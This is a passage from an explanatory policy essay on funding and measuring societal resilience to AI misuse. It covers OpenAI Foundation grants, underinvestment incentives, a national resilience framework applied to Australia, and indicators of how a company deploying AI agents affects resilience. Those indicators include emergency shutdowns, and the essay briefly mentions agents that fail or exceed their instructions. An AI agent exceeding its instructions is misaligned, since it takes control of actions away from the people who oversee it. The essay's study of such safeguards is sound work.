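The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That wealth is in shares, not cash, and the foundation's grants that year came to about 0.02% of it. The company's restructuring happened only that October, so the low figure is a poor guide to the foundation's later giving. Spending has since risen sharply. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, though it had paid out only part of that by early December.

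Resilience is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes. The foundation is giving another $50 million to 163 nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These may be good causes, but funding them will do little to prevent cyberattacks. The foundation is also giving more than $125 million for health datasets, some of them on epidemiology, which might help a little against an engineered disease.

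OpenAI's own $1 billion consists of subsidised access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Free tools and training could be very useful to a water company that has someone to use them. But the $1 billion figure depends partly on what OpenAI charges for its own products, and the programme introduces those products to many potential customers. As with Project Glasswing's credits, a much smaller sum in cash would help volunteer maintainers more.

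The £4 million in British grants is a tiny public contribution. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, which means they invested as much as the grants in less than two hours on average. The American government is paying for hospital security through ARPA-H, but its health department has set preparation back by cancelling mRNA vaccine projects.

Counting only money labelled "AI resilience" understates what governments do. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a project called TRACTOR, which aims to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Translating them would make attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged the known investments in resilience small compared with investment in AI. OpenAI's later promises narrow that gap somewhat, to the extent that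 it keeps them.

### Why private actors invest too little

The company that pays for a defence often gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free program, and repairs costing $1 million would save each company $5,000. Together they would save $5 million, but a company that paid for all the repairs itself would lose $995,000. Even if they agreed to contribute $1,000 each, every company would be tempted to keep its money and let the others pay.

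An organisation's defences may also be worth little unless other organisations invest in theirs. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with excellent security may still have to cancel operations if hackers shut down its water supplier.

AI developers also have as weak an incentive to delay as to prepare, because they bear only part of the harm if someone misuses their models. A developer that holds back a model loses all the sales, while most of the added safety goes to people who would never have been its customers. Voluntary action will therefore tend to produce too little of both.

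Governments can change these incentives. Bengio and colleagues discuss tax credits, public procurement, insurance, legal liability and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. An advance commitment would suit a new vaccine, because a manufacturer could build a factory knowing it had a buyer. Liability would work best for closed models, because their developers keep control of them. If a criminal modifies an open-weight model and uses it in an attack, it is unclear whom the victim should sue.

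Donors can fill some of the funding gaps. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that valuable scientific datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason or money to create them. Repairs to free software may go undone for the same reason. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so it has a financial reason to prefer paying for defences over delaying a release. Unlike most donors, it could do either, because it controls the company.

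### How to measure resilience

A government that wants to end a delay when defences are ready needs a way to tell whether they are. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity means the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk or prepare people for it. Assessors then choose things they can observe or count as indicators of each.

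| What they assess | Sample indicators for hacking | Sample indicators for biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, number of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person, population density |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, how quickly organisations install patches | Stockpiles of medicines, trained emergency staff |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff, rules for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term emergency planning |

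Such an assessment could affect how a company releases a model. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might make its model refuse more requests in a country with weak cyber defences. This would not restrict open-weight models, but it could let a company release a closed model sooner in better-prepared countries.

Applying the framework to Australia showed how misleading a single indicator can be. An international cybersecurity index put the country in its top tier, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. A high rank can also simply mean that other countries are even less prepared. Australia ranked second in the world on the part of a health security index that covers dangerous research, but it scored only 50% and had no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale.

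Some of the indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues estimated how many security professionals Australia has from its 1.8 million software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of whom presumably don't work in security. Much of the health data came from 2021. They did not calculate an overall score, because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries.

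Indexes can also predict poorly. The 2019 edition of that health security index ranked the United States first in the world, shortly before a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans. It is easier to count laboratories and written plans than to judge whether people will trust officials or follow the plans.

### Measuring what companies contribute

In 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to ask how a company that deploys AI agents strengthens or weakens a society's ability to withstand AI. Agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers chose 16 indicators. Those for vulnerability include how widely customers use the company's agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Those for coping include whether someone can quickly stop an agent and repair the damage. Those for adaptation include public reporting of incidents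 and payments to outsiders who find flaws.

They tested the method on 21 public Microsoft documents, searching for 306 keywords and sorting 142 relevant passages by indicator. Microsoft's disclosures were strongest on resilience measures that matched its products, such as controls on an AI agent's identity and permissions. They were weaker on commitments that could cost it money, including firm limits set in advance, emergency shutdowns and compensation for people its agents harm. Microsoft required internal notice of many high-risk uses but did not prohibit them, and it left much of the responsibility for safe use to customers.

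This is a useful way to check whether a company that talks about resilience is passing the work to others. But it measures what a company publishes, which may differ from what it does. Microsoft could have an excellent shutdown procedure that it has never described, or describe one that doesn't work. The number of relevant passages is also misleading. Risk thresholds had the most, with 25, although Simons and colleagues found the company weak on firm limits. If governments rewarded high scores, companies could improve theirs by writing more documents.

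The method is also narrower than its name suggests. Its indicators mostly concern agents that fail or exceed their instructions. A company could do well on nearly all of them and still publish a model that helped someone make a pathogen. One indicator, on whether the company provides AI tools for defence, does cover protection against outside attackers.

### Defences that nobody has tested against AI

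In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* described current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Some, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence about how well most measures work against AI-related harm, and many of the report's examples come from older dangers unrelated to AI. A measure that works in one country may fail in another with a different language or weaker public services.

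An untested defence can still be useful. Offline backups, for instance, should work whether or not an AI model wrote the attack. The case is weaker for defences that rely on a slow attacker. A plan that gives staff a day to shut off part of a network might have worked against human hackers but could fail against an agent that crosses the network in an hour.

Some tests would be fairly cheap. A regulator could send harmless decoy orders to DNA manufacturers and count how many they filled. A health ministry could have an AI agent attack copies of several hospital networks, some divided and some not, and compare how far it got. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well on their indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. Investigators of the October 2026 attacks could similarly compare victims that had installed particular defences with victims that had not.

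The lack of testing also affects the choice in the invented example, which assumed that the programme always worked. If the programme fails half the time, and preparation still takes 12 months when it fails, the expected exposure falls only to 4.5 months and the unreliable control becomes the better choice. The programme has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to beat the control. If each measure fails half the time, independently of the other, using both still reduces the expected exposure to 2.75 months.
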